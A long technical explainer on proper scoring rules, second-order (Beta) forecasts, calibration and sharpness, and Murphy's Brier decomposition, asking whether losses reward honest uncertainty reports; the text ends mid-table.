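# Proper scoring rules and second-order losses: testing whether a model reports its uncertainty honestly

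## Probabilities, uncertainty about probabilities, and honest reporting

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as 70% rain and 30% dry, or 0.92 benign and 0.08 malignant. Meteorologists and central banks publish such forecasts, and most neural network classifiers produce one for each input. A scoring rule, or loss, gives the forecast a numerical score once the outcome is known, and lower scores are better.

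Losses are used to rank forecasters and to train models. Training consists largely of adjusting a model until its average loss on past examples is low, so the model drifts towards whatever report earns the lowest loss, whether or not the evidence supports it. Statisticians call a loss proper if forecasters can minimise their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe. Since about 2018, some machine learning research has also asked models to report how unsure they are about those probabilities. Whether a loss can reward honesty about this further uncertainty is a separate question, and the answer is less encouraging.

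### Two forecasters and one coin

Two forecasters each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. The veteran has tossed this coin 10,000 times and counted 5,000 heads. The newcomer has never seen it and regards every possible bias as equally likely. If both then watch the coin land heads ten times in a row, the newcomer's forecast rises to about 92%, while the veteran's rises only to 50.05%.

Let θ denote the coin's true probability of heads. The 50% is a first-order forecast, a probability distribution over outcomes. Each forecaster also has a second-order forecast Q, a probability distribution over first-order forecasts, which gives a weight to every possible value of θ. The veteran's Q is a thin spike at 1/2, and the newcomer's is flat from 0 to 1. The mean forecast, which is the average of θ over Q, is 1/2 for both. Their Qs differ in spread, which is how widely Q is dispersed around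 its mean.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use almost the same pair of coins to criticize standard Bayesian prediction, except that one coin is known to be fair rather than tossed 10,000 times. Bayesian prediction averages the forecasts of the hypotheses, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis. The average is 1/2 for both coins, so it doesn't show that we are ignorant about one of them. Classifiers have the same problem. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) points out that a network may give two classes 50% each either because the input lies where the classes overlap or because the network lacks the data to tell them apart.

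Does anyone need the spread? A person who must bet on the next toss, with no way to decline, can ignore it, and Bayesians have long used this argument in favour of a single probability. But people can often refuse a decision or put it off while they look for more information. Ten practice tosses are worth paying for if you are the newcomer and nearly worthless if you are the veteran. Philosophers have a related pair of terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out: the balance of evidence is the direction in which it points, and its weight is how much of it there is. The two forecasters have evidence of equal balance and very unequal weight. (The same entry describes a rival way to represent the newcomer, as a set of probabilities with no weights on its members.)

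Two papers from the 1980s, which went online much later, dispute that the extra layer adds anything. Kyburg, in *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013), shows that higher-order probabilities can always be replaced by the marginals of a joint distribution. For the coin, this is a joint distribution over bias and outcome, whose marginal over bias is Q and whose marginal over outcome gives the 50%. Pearl goes further in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013), arguing that information about the accuracy of a probability is already part of the model that supplied it. This seems right for a reasoner who has the whole model. It is little help to a doctor who receives only the number 0.5 from a network, so a separate report of spread is useful there.

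### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true outcome probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what those probabilities are. The veteran's uncertainty about the next toss is almost entirely aleatoric, while the newcomer's is also epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate purely epistemic uncertainty by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who doesn't know Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but could find it in a dictionary. They also borrow a weather example from Kull and Flach, in which a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best estimate based on hardly any data.

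The usual claim that more information reduces epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged holds only once the inputs have been fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin toss as a counterexample, since anyone who knew the coin's full physical state in flight could predict the face better than chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about data. Two classes that overlap on one measured feature may separate cleanly once a second is available, in which case the seemingly irreducible uncertainty was due to the missing feature. But a model with more inputs needs more data to fit, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary between the two as a modelling decision about where to stop refining.

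The same paper adds ontological uncertainty, which neither term covers and which is doubt about whether the variables and categories are adequate. For example, somebody may swap the coin between tosses, or a new rule may declare some tosses invalid. A distribution over θ cannot represent either event, so even an honest second-order forecast covers only uncertainty within the variables and categories it assumes.

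Even within this framework, people disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. A common method uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, which equals 1 bit for a fair coin. The entropy of the mean forecast is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual coins in Q is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. For the newcomer, the total is 1 bit and the average over all biases is 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, test the definitions on a learner who has narrowed θ down to two values, 0 and 1, and cannot choose between them. Under the entropy method, the whole bit is epistemic, the highest value possible, because the two candidates disagree completely. Under a rival set of axioms, which Wimmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, epistemic uncertainty depends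 on how many candidates remain, so the same learner has almost none. In a third view, epistemic uncertainty depends on how much training data lies close to the input.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the same model had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The methods ranged from ensembles of networks to evidential deep learning, which trains one network to output Q directly. A number labelled "epistemic" therefore may not measure anything that the aleatoric estimate misses. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes replacing the two-way scheme altogether. The dispute over summary numbers matters less for judging a report than it might seem, because one can check whether Q as a whole matches the evidence before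 summarising it.

### The Beta distribution as a picture of belief

For a coin, the standard way to write down Q is the Beta distribution. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density at θ is proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1).

Its mean is a/(a+b) and its variance is ab / [(a+b)² (a+b+1)]. With a = b = 1 the density is flat, which is the newcomer's belief. To update on tosses, a forecaster adds the number of heads to a and the number of tails to b. One who starts from Beta(1,1) and sees 7 heads in 10 tosses moves to Beta(8,4), with mean 8/12 = 0.667 and variance 32/1872 = 0.017. The mean is slightly below the observed 0.7 because the flat starting belief acts like one imaginary head and one imaginary tail.

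| Evidence, from a flat start | Belief | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (the newcomer) | Beta(1,1) | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.289 |
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | Beta(8,4) | 0.667 | 0.017 | 0.131 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 tosses | Beta(701,301) | 0.700 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses (the veteran) | Beta(5001,5001) | 0.500 | 0.000025 | 0.005 |

The newcomer jumps to 92% because ten heads change the newcomer's distribution from Beta(1,1) to Beta(11,1), whose mean is 11/12. The same ten heads change the veteran's distribution from Beta(5001,5001) to Beta(5011,5001), whose mean is still about 50%. The Dirichlet distribution generalizes the Beta to several classes, with one parameter for each class.

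The starting belief, or prior, affects the result. Someone who has handled many coins and found most of them close to fair might start at Beta(10,10). The same 7 heads in 10 tosses take that person to Beta(17,13), with mean 0.567 and standard deviation 0.089. Two people with different priors can therefore watch the same tosses and report different spreads without either making a mistake. The disagreement would fade with thousands of tosses, but the spread matters most when data are scarce, and that is when the prior strongly affects it.

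### Expected loss

A forecaster who wants a low loss has to choose a report before knowing the outcome, so the sensible approach is to minimize expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. For example, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 for rain and 0 for dry. Suppose the forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain.

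- Report 0.7: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.
- Report 0.9: 0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

If it rains, the exaggerated report has a lower loss than the honest one (0.01 against 0.09), but if it stays dry, its loss is much higher. Weighted by what the forecaster believes, exaggerating adds 0.04 to the expected loss. The remaining 0.21 comes from uncertainty about the weather, and no forecaster with the same information could expect to avoid it.

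This sum uses the forecaster's own probabilities, so expected loss describes which report a forecaster has reason to give, based on a belief that may be poor. If we use the true probabilities instead, the sum gives the report's average loss over many such days.

### Accuracy, calibration, sharpness and honesty

People praise forecasts for at least four virtues and often confuse them. Imagine a town where the barometer is low on half of all mornings and high on the other half. It rains on 50% of the low mornings and 10% of the high ones, so the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, is 30%. Four forecasters work there. The almanac reader has no barometer, knows only the base rate, and gives 30% every day. The barometer reader gives 50% on low mornings and 10% on high ones. The enthusiast also reads the barometer but trusts it far too much, and sincerely gives 90% on low mornings and 0%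 on high ones. The cautious official knows that the chances are 50% and 10% but gives 30% every day to avoid complaints.

| Forecaster | Report on low / high mornings | Average Brier score | Calibrated | Sharp | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac reader | 30% / 30% | 0.21 | yes | no | yes |
| Barometer reader | 50% / 10% | 0.17 | yes | moderately | yes |
| Enthusiast | 90% / 0% | 0.255 | no | very | yes |
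| Cautious official | 30% / 30% | 0.21 | yes | no | no |

Accuracy here means closeness to what happened, measured by the average Brier score. In machine learning, the word more often means the share of cases in which the most probable class was correct. According to an online guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, this share can mislead because it depends heavily on the most common category. In the town, it doesn't distinguish the almanac reader from the barometer reader, because both sets of forecasts are right on 70% of days when turned into yes-or-no calls.

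Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies among cases with the same forecast. Rain falls on 30% of the days for which the almanac reader forecasts 30%, so the almanac reader is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are almost uninformative. They lack sharpness, which for yes-or-no events means distance from the base rate. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, whereas calibration depends on both forecasts and events. A forecaster can therefore be arbitrarily sharp without any evidence about the weather, and the enthusiast comes close to doing this. Gneiting et al. recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts that remain calibrated.

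Their simulation shows why calibration alone is not a sufficient test. They drew 10,000 outcomes and compared four forecasters of a continuous quantity. One knew the distribution behind each outcome, one always issued the long-run distribution, and two made deliberate errors. A standard calibration check produced an essentially flat histogram for all four, which is the sign of a good forecaster.

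A forecaster is honest when the report agrees with the belief. The meteorologist Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, called this consistency and distinguished it from quality, the match between forecasts and observations, and from value, the benefit to people who act on the forecasts. An honest forecaster can still be wrong, like the enthusiast, whose reports match bad beliefs. A forecaster can also have a respectable record while being dishonest, and sometimes has a decent motive. For example, forecasters may deliberately over-forecast an event when missing it would have serious consequences, as CAWCR illustrates with fog at airports.

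The official and the almanac reader have identical forecasts, outcomes and scores, but only the almanac reader is honest. Checking forecasts against outcomes can't tell them apart, because the record doesn't show what either of them believed. We can, however, examine the incentive to be honest. Withholding the barometer reading worsens the official's Brier score by an average of 0.04 a day, so an official who cared about the score would stop withholding it.

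### What honesty means for a trained model

An examiner cannot assume that a neural network has a private opinion to compare with its output, so the definition of "honest" should not depend on one. For a trained model, it means that the training loss or the test gives no report an advantage over the one that the model's information supports. Honesty in this sense is primarily a property of the training or testing setup. A good setup can still produce a bad report if training stops early or the data are unrepresentative, but a bad setup pushes the model away from the supported report even when everything else goes well.

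A predicted outcome can be compared with the true outcome, and a first-order forecast with the true probability. For example, there is a true frequency of rain on low-barometer mornings, which one can estimate by observing enough of them. A second-order forecast Q has no true counterpart, as Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) explain, because θ is a single fixed number and there is no true distribution of θ to sample from. Q represents the learner's belief about that number. Bengs et al. want a loss for second-order forecasts to favour a Q that puts high probability on the true θ and is faithful, meaning that it expresses the learner's uncertainty appropriately. They find faithfulness an especially delicate requirement, and wonder how observed class labels could ever test it.

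With a flat prior, 7 heads in 10 tosses of a coin give a Beta(8,4) distribution for the probability of heads. Suppose a model instead reports Beta(800,400), which overstates the evidence about a hundredfold. The standard deviation falls from 0.131 to 0.014, a precision that would take roughly a thousand tosses to justify. But the mean is still 0.667, so a Brier score computed on the mean is the same for both reports, now and on any later toss.

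The coin is an easy case because all the tosses share one θ. Bengs and colleagues note that a learner usually gets at most one outcome for each input, such as one diagnosis for a photograph of a mole. One outcome is not enough to estimate a probability, so the learner has to use outcomes from similar inputs and assume that their probabilities are similar too. How similar the inputs must be is a modelling choice. Pooling a thousand loosely similar photographs supports a narrow Q, while pooling only the ten closest supports a wide one, even though the training pictures are the same.

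## How to check that a loss rewards honest probabilities

Under the Brier score, the barometer reader came first among the town's four forecasters with 0.17, and the enthusiast came last with 0.255. If the town switches to absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, the enthusiast comes first with an average of 0.30, the barometer reader comes second with 0.34, and the other two get 0.42. Leaving out the square turns a loss that rewards honest probabilities into one that rewards exaggeration. A few lines of algebra will usually show which kind a given loss is.

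### Proper and strictly proper losses

Let p be the probability of rain that the forecaster believes, q the probability the forecaster reports, and y the outcome, coded 1 for rain and 0 for dry. Write ℓ(q, y) for the loss. The expected loss of reporting q while believing p is

L(q; p) = p × ℓ(q, 1) + (1 − p) × ℓ(q, 0).

The loss is proper if L(p; p) ≤ L(q; p) for every belief p and every report q. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. With more than two outcomes, p and q become lists of probabilities and the sum runs over all the outcomes, but the definition is the same. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that multiplying a loss by a positive constant or adding a quantity that depends only on the outcome doesn't change the best report. The choice of base for the logarithm in log loss therefore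 doesn't change it either.

Papers differ in their sign convention, so readers need to check it first. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; the report version of a 2007 article) treats scores as rewards, so higher is better and every inequality above flips.

The idea came from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters who worked out which forecast would score well instead of what the weather would do, a habit he called "hedging" or "playing the system". His remedy was to add up the squared differences between forecast and outcome over all the categories. With two categories, rain and no rain, this gives twice the Brier score used here, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. Ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting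 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier noted that 30% is the best forecast for anyone who must give the same one every time, which is a special case of properness.

Good proposed log loss in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel credit a 1956 paper by McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general requirement.

### The check, worked for a belief of 70%

The definition translates directly into a procedure.

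1. Fix a belief p.
2. Write down the expected loss L(q; p) of an arbitrary report q.
3. Find the q that makes it smallest, looking at the endpoints 0 and 1 as well as at points where the slope is zero.
4. See whether q = p is among the minimisers, and whether it is the only one, for every p from 0 to 1.

For the Brier score, the expected loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope in q is 2(q − p), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the only minimum is at q = p. The expected loss also equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is unavoidable and equals 0.21 for a belief of 70%. The second is the extra loss from reporting something other than the belief.

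Log loss is −ln q if it rains and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope is (q − p) / [q(1 − q)]. The slope has the same sign as q − p, so log loss is also strictly proper.

Absolute error is 1 − q if it rains and q if it doesn't. The expected loss is p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q, so the minimum lies at one end. A forecaster minimizes it by reporting 1 when p is above 1/2 and 0 when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.7, the honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.30. The fourth step covers every p because absolute error passes the check at p = 0, at p = 1, and at p = 1/2, where every report has the same expected loss. Someone who tried only those three beliefs would mistake it for a proper loss.

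Right-or-wrong accuracy gives a loss of 0 if the outcome reported as more probable occurs, 1 if it doesn't, and 1/2 for a report of exactly 0.5. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a loss of 0.30 from any report above one half. The honest report of 0.7 gives the lowest expected loss, so the loss is proper, but reports of 0.51 and 1 do equally well, so it isn't strictly proper. Training or judging a model on accuracy alone therefore neither rewards nor penalizes exaggerated confidence.

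| Expected loss when p = 0.7 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 | strictly proper |
| Log loss | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.765 | infinite | strictly proper |
| Right or wrong | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | proper, not strictly |
| Absolute error | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 | improper |

When the algebra is awkward, a computer can do the same check on a grid, calculating L(q; p) for p and q in steps of 0.01 and recording the best q for each p. If for any p some q gives a lower loss than q = p, by more than rounding error, the loss is improper. If none does, that is good evidence that the loss is proper but not proof, because it could still fail between grid points or very close to 0 and 1. The check also works on a reward for a language model that states its confidence.

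### How a proper loss becomes improper

Most people who use an improper loss probably didn't set out to. They took a proper one and adjusted it for some sensible reason.

Class weights are a common adjustment in machine learning. If only a tenth of cases are malignant, an engineer may multiply the loss on malignant cases by 5 so that the model doesn't neglect them. A constant multiplier is harmless only when it is the same for every outcome. With a weight w on one outcome, the best report under either the Brier score or log loss is

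q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

For p = 0.1 and w = 5, this is 0.36, so training pushes the model to report more than three times the supported probability. Anyone who knows w can correct the reported probability by solving the equation for p, but a doctor who sees only the 0.36 cannot.

Capping log loss makes it improper. Log loss is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, so programmers often limit it. Suppose the cap is ln 100, about 4.6. A forecaster who believes an event has a 2% chance then has an expected loss of 0.098 for reporting 2% and 0.092 for reporting 0%. Clipping the forecast instead, so that reports below 1% count as 1% and reports above 99% count as 99%, keeps the loss proper, although it is no longer strictly proper at the extremes.

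Skill scores compare a forecaster with a reference forecast such as the base rate. For the Brier score, the skill is 1 minus the forecaster's average score divided by the reference's average score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores of this form are generally improper even when the underlying loss is proper. A single forecast shows why. Suppose the reference gives a 30% chance of rain and the forecaster believes the chance is 70%. The reference's Brier score is 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry, so dividing by it weights the forecaster's error more than five times as heavily on a dry day. Reporting 70% honestly gives an expected skill of −0.76. The best possible report is 30%, which copies the reference and guarantees a skill of 0. Over many forecasts, the denominator hardly depends on any one outcome, and Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging then becomes negligible.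 A Brier skill score is therefore fairly safe over thousands of cases but not over a dozen.

A fourth adjustment penalises stated uncertainty directly. The predictive model choice criterion, which some statisticians use to compare models of numerical data, adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean. Gneiting and Raftery observe that a forecaster does best by reporting the mean as a certainty. Any variance the forecaster states increases the loss, whatever the outcome.

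A proper loss can fail on incomplete data. In medical studies, some patients leave before the event of interest occurs, so researchers know only that it had not happened by a certain date. Waghmare and Ziegel cite Rindt and colleagues, who found in 2022 that two popular adaptations of proper losses to such data are improper.

### Each proper loss is a family of tangents

The representation theorem describes all proper losses, so we don't have to test candidates one by one. McCarthy stated a version in 1956 for a finite number of outcomes. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971), Hendrickson and Buehler used convex analysis to generalise it to probability densities. Savage published his own treatment of the finite case the same year, and Gneiting and Raftery later proved the theorem for outcomes of nearly any kind.

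For a fixed report q, the graph of expected loss against the belief p is a straight line from ℓ(q, 0) at p = 0 to ℓ(q, 1) at p = 1. Each possible report has its own line. The expected loss of an honest report is H(p) = L(p; p). If the loss is proper, the honest report's line is the lowest at each p, so H is the lower edge of the whole family of lines. The lower edge of a set of straight lines is always concave, meaning that it is straight or curves downwards like an arch. The line for report q meets H at p = q and never passes below it, so it is a tangent to H.

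The argument also runs backwards. Start with any concave H, draw the tangent at q, and read off its heights at the two ends:

ℓ(q, y) = H(q) + H′(q) × (y − q),

where H′ is the slope of H. A tangent to a concave curve is never below the curve, so an honest report always has the lowest expected loss. A regular loss (roughly, one that is infinite only when a forecast of zero comes true) is therefore proper if and only if some concave H generates it in this way, and strictly proper if and only if H has no straight stretches. For several outcomes, the tangent line becomes a tangent plane. H is the entropy of the loss.

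The **Brier score** comes from H(p) = p(1 − p), whose slope is 1 − 2p. If it rains, the formula gives q(1 − q) + (1 − 2q)(1 − q) = (1 − q)². If it stays dry, it gives q(1 − q) − (1 − 2q)q = q².

**Log loss.** Let H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the Shannon entropy with natural logarithms. Its slope is ln(1 − p) − ln p. The loss is −ln q if it rains, because the terms in ln(1 − q) cancel, and −ln(1 − q) if it stays dry, because the terms in ln q cancel.

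Right-or-wrong accuracy has a tent-shaped entropy, which rises in a straight line to 1/2 at p = 1/2 and then falls in a straight line. All beliefs on one side of the tent share a single tangent, so the loss can't distinguish between them. Checking that the entropy H is concave is not enough on its own, as absolute error shows. Its expected loss for an honest report is 2p(1 − p), which is concave, but the lines are not tangents to this curve. At p = 0.7 the curve has slope −0.8 while the line for a report of 0.7 has slope −0.4, so the line cuts through the curve.

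The gap between the tangent at q and the curve at p is the excess loss from reporting q while believing p:

d(p, q) = H(q) + H′(q) × (p − q) − H(p).

For smooth H, this is a Bregman divergence. It is never negative, and for a strictly proper loss it is zero only when q = p. For the Brier score it equals (p − q)². For log loss it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

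A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score by reporting either 0.5 or 0.9. Under log loss, reporting 0.5 adds 0.082 and reporting 0.9 adds 0.154, so overstating confidence adds nearly twice as much as understating it. This added expected loss, called the divergence, may also change when the belief and the report are swapped. Under log loss, reporting 0.7 while believing 0.9 adds only 0.116, compared with 0.154 for the reverse.

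### Forecasts of a quantity

Many forecasts concern a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and take the form of a whole distribution over possible values. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the quantity turns out to be at most x. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the observed value y is at most x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the expression inside the integral is a Brier score for the yes-or-no event "the temperature is at most x". An honest F(x) minimises the expected Brier score at every threshold at once, so it also minimises the total. Waghmare and Ziegel give the condition for strict properness, which is that the distributions have finite means.

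An equivalent formula is often easier to compute. If X and X′ are drawn independently from the forecast, the CRPS is the average distance between X and the observation, minus half the average distance between X and X′. Suppose a forecaster believes tomorrow's temperature will be 10°C or 14°C with equal probability. The honest forecast has a CRPS of 2 − 1 = 1 whichever occurs. For a single-valued forecast, the CRPS reduces to absolute error, so forecasting 12°C with certainty has a loss of 2 either way, and forecasting 10°C with certainty has a loss of 0 or 4, which averages 2. The CRPS is in the same units as the observation, here degrees, which makes it easy to interpret.

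For a quantity, log loss is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the observed value. A density can be arbitrarily high over a narrow enough interval, which caused problems at a 2005 machine learning competition in Southampton. Gneiting and Raftery explain that when the target values are actually discrete, log loss encourages forecasters to place tall spikes of density on them. The CRPS avoids this problem because a narrow spike barely changes F. It also rewards probability placed near the observed value, which log loss ignores.

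Gneiting and Raftery tested several losses on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead in the first half of 2000. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model with different starting conditions. The runs agreed too closely, as the typical error of their average was 3.30 millibars, about 1.55 times their typical spread of 2.13. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set of five into a bell curve around the average, multiplied its standard deviation by a factor r, and looked for the r that gave the best average score under each loss.

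| Loss, as applied to the forecast density | Best r | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 2.41 | yes |
| Quadratic score (the Brier score's counterpart for densities) | 2.18 | yes |
| Spherical score (density at the outcome, rescaled by the density's overall size) | 1.84 | yes |
| CRPS | 1.62 | yes |
| Linear score (density at the outcome) | 0.05 | no |
| Probability score (probability within 1 millibar of the outcome) | 0.02 | no |

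The two improper scores lead to forecasts whose spread is at most one twentieth of one that was already too small, even though both scores reward putting probability where the observation fell. For a yes-or-no event, the linear score is absolute error with the sign reversed.

### Choosing among proper losses

All four proper losses in the pressure study showed that the spread was too small, but their best factors range from 1.62 to 2.41. No single factor suits every day, and each loss is minimized by a different compromise. Log loss gives the largest factor because the five runs nearly coincided on some days, which made the bell curves so narrow that an ordinary error fell far out in the tail. Log loss is very large there unless the factor r is large.

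Different proper losses can also rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 5%, and that Ann always says 0.1% while Ben always says 12%. Ann ranks higher under the Brier score, with an excess of 0.0024 to Ben's 0.0049, but Ben ranks higher under log loss, with an excess of 0.029 to Ann's 0.148. Someone who always said 5% would beat them both under either loss.

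To decide between Ann and Ben, it helps to ask what people do with the forecasts. Consider a resident who will put out sandbags if the chance of a flood exceeds a threshold c. Sandbagging for nothing costs c, and failing to sandbag before a flood costs 1 − c. (With these costs, sandbagging is the better choice exactly when the probability is above c.) Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper loss for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of such costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If the weight on threshold c is w(c), then

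ℓ(q, 1) = ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc, and ℓ(q, 0) = ∫ from 0 to q of c w(c) dc.

A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, where the loss is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. A weight of 1/[c(1 − c)] gives log loss. Right-or-wrong accuracy puts all its weight on the threshold 1/2. For a smooth loss, the weight equals minus the second derivative of the entropy, so the tangent and sandbag descriptions are equivalent.

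Ann's forecast misleads residents whose thresholds lie between 0.1% and 5%, and Ben's misleads those with thresholds between 5% and 12%. Log loss puts about 250 times as much weight on a threshold of 0.1% as on one of 50%, while the Brier score weights them equally. Log loss is better suited to forecasts that will guide evacuations or screening for a rare disease, where people should act on small probabilities. The Brier score is better suited when most decisions depend on whether something is more likely than not.

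Proper losses differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors. A model that gives probability 0.000001 to the recorded outcome has a log loss of 13.8 on that case, and a model that gives it exactly zero has an infinite average for the whole test. The Brier score can't exceed 1 on any case. An infinite loss is defensible if the model ruled out something that happened. It is harder to defend if the label is wrong, and large data sets contain many wrong labels. The Brier score is probably the safer main metric for noisy test data, but reporting log loss beside it would expose overconfidence that the Brier score penalizes only lightly.

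For quantities, the CRPS is similarly less sensitive to extreme cases than log loss, in Gneiting and Raftery's experience. But when some observations come from much wider distributions than others, the wide ones dominate the average CRPS, a different bias that Waghmare and Ziegel credit Bolin and Wallin with describing. Waghmare and Ziegel also show that, for any proper loss, a given distribution has others with expected losses as close as one likes but a different kind of tail. An average score is therefore poor evidence that a forecast gives the right chance of a record-breaking flood.

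### What properness leaves open

Properness concerns the expected loss under a belief, but a training algorithm minimises the average loss on its training examples. If each input appears once, that average is lowest when the model gives probability 1 to every recorded outcome, which makes both the Brier score and log loss zero. Training therefore pushes a network large enough to memorise its training set towards certainty, and a strictly proper loss only strengthens that push. Testing the network on held-out data can reveal the problem.

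Even unlimited data cannot fix a model that is unable to express the right probabilities. In the town example, rain follows 50% of low-barometer mornings and 10% of high ones. Suppose a model's forecast for high mornings must always be half its forecast for low ones. Minimising the Brier score then gives forecasts of 44% for low mornings and 22% for high ones, while minimising log loss gives about 42% and 21%. Neither pair of forecasts is calibrated, although both losses are strictly proper. A model can also get a good average score when its forecasts are informative but poorly calibrated, so forecasters split the Brier score into parts to measure the two separately.

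A proper loss rewards forecasters for honestly reporting what they know, but the reward may be too small to make learning more worthwhile. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a LessWrong post, calculates the expected gain from learning a fact when a forecaster is paid by log loss multiplied by a constant b. The gain is b times the mutual information between the fact and the outcome, which is how much learning the fact reduces the outcome's entropy on average. Reading the town's barometer lowers the expected log loss from 0.61 to 0.51, so at b = £10 the reading is worth about £1. A forecaster who would have to pay £2 for a barometer will therefore go without one and report the base rate, which is still their honest forecast.

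Paying forecasters a fixed amount less for each unit of a proper loss encourages honesty only in those who value each additional pound equally. A cautious forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% will report a number closer to 50%, because a report of 50% gets the same Brier score whether or not it rains. A forecaster who can influence the event also has an incentive to make the outcome more predictable.

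Contests weaken the incentive for honesty even more. Suppose 100 contestants forecast ten independent events, and all of them believe each event has a 70% chance. The lowest total Brier score wins the only prize, and ties are settled by lot. If everyone is honest, each contestant has a 1% chance of winning. If one contestant instead reports 100% for all ten events, the other 99 still tie with each other, and the one contestant beats them all whenever at least nine events occur, which has a probability of 15%. Exaggerating therefore raises the chance of winning, even though it worsens the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30 per event. On public platforms such as Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses log loss, a proper loss encourages honesty only to the extent that users care more about their score than their ranking.

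Market scoring rules, which Hanson proposed in 2003 and Waghmare and Ziegel describe, encourage several forecasters to be honest by paying each for the improvement they make. A current forecast is always on display, and anyone may replace it. When the outcome is known, each participant receives the loss of the forecast they replaced minus the loss of their own, or pays the difference if their own loss is larger. Participants can't change the earlier forecast's loss, so a person who trades only once and wants the highest expected payment can do no better than post the probability they believe.

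## How to measure calibration separately from accuracy

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in half of the cases and a 50% chance in the other half. Forecaster A says 30% every time. Forecaster B can tell the two kinds of case apart but exaggerates the difference, saying 0% for the low-risk cases and 60% for the high-risk ones. If we count forecasts above 50% as "yes" and the rest as "no", both forecasters are right 70% of the time. The event happens in 30% of all cases, so A's calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, is 0. B is 10 points too low on half the cases and 10 points too high on the rest, so its calibration error is 0.1. Yet B has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.18 against A's 0.21.

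B scores better because its forecasts contain information that A's don't. We can split the Brier score to measure how much this information improves the score and how much the exaggeration worsens it.

### Murphy's decomposition

Group the cases by forecast. In a group with forecast q where the event happens with frequency r, the average Brier score is r(1 − r) + (q − r)². This is the expression from the properness check, with the observed frequency in place of the belief. Now average over all the groups, and write r̄ for the base rate. The average of r(1 − r) equals r̄(1 − r̄) minus the variance of r across the groups, so

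Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where reliability is the average of (q − r)², resolution is the average of (r − r̄)², and uncertainty is r̄(1 − r̄). Murphy published this decomposition in 1973. For B it gives 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.18.

| Forecaster | Forecasts (low / high risk) | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
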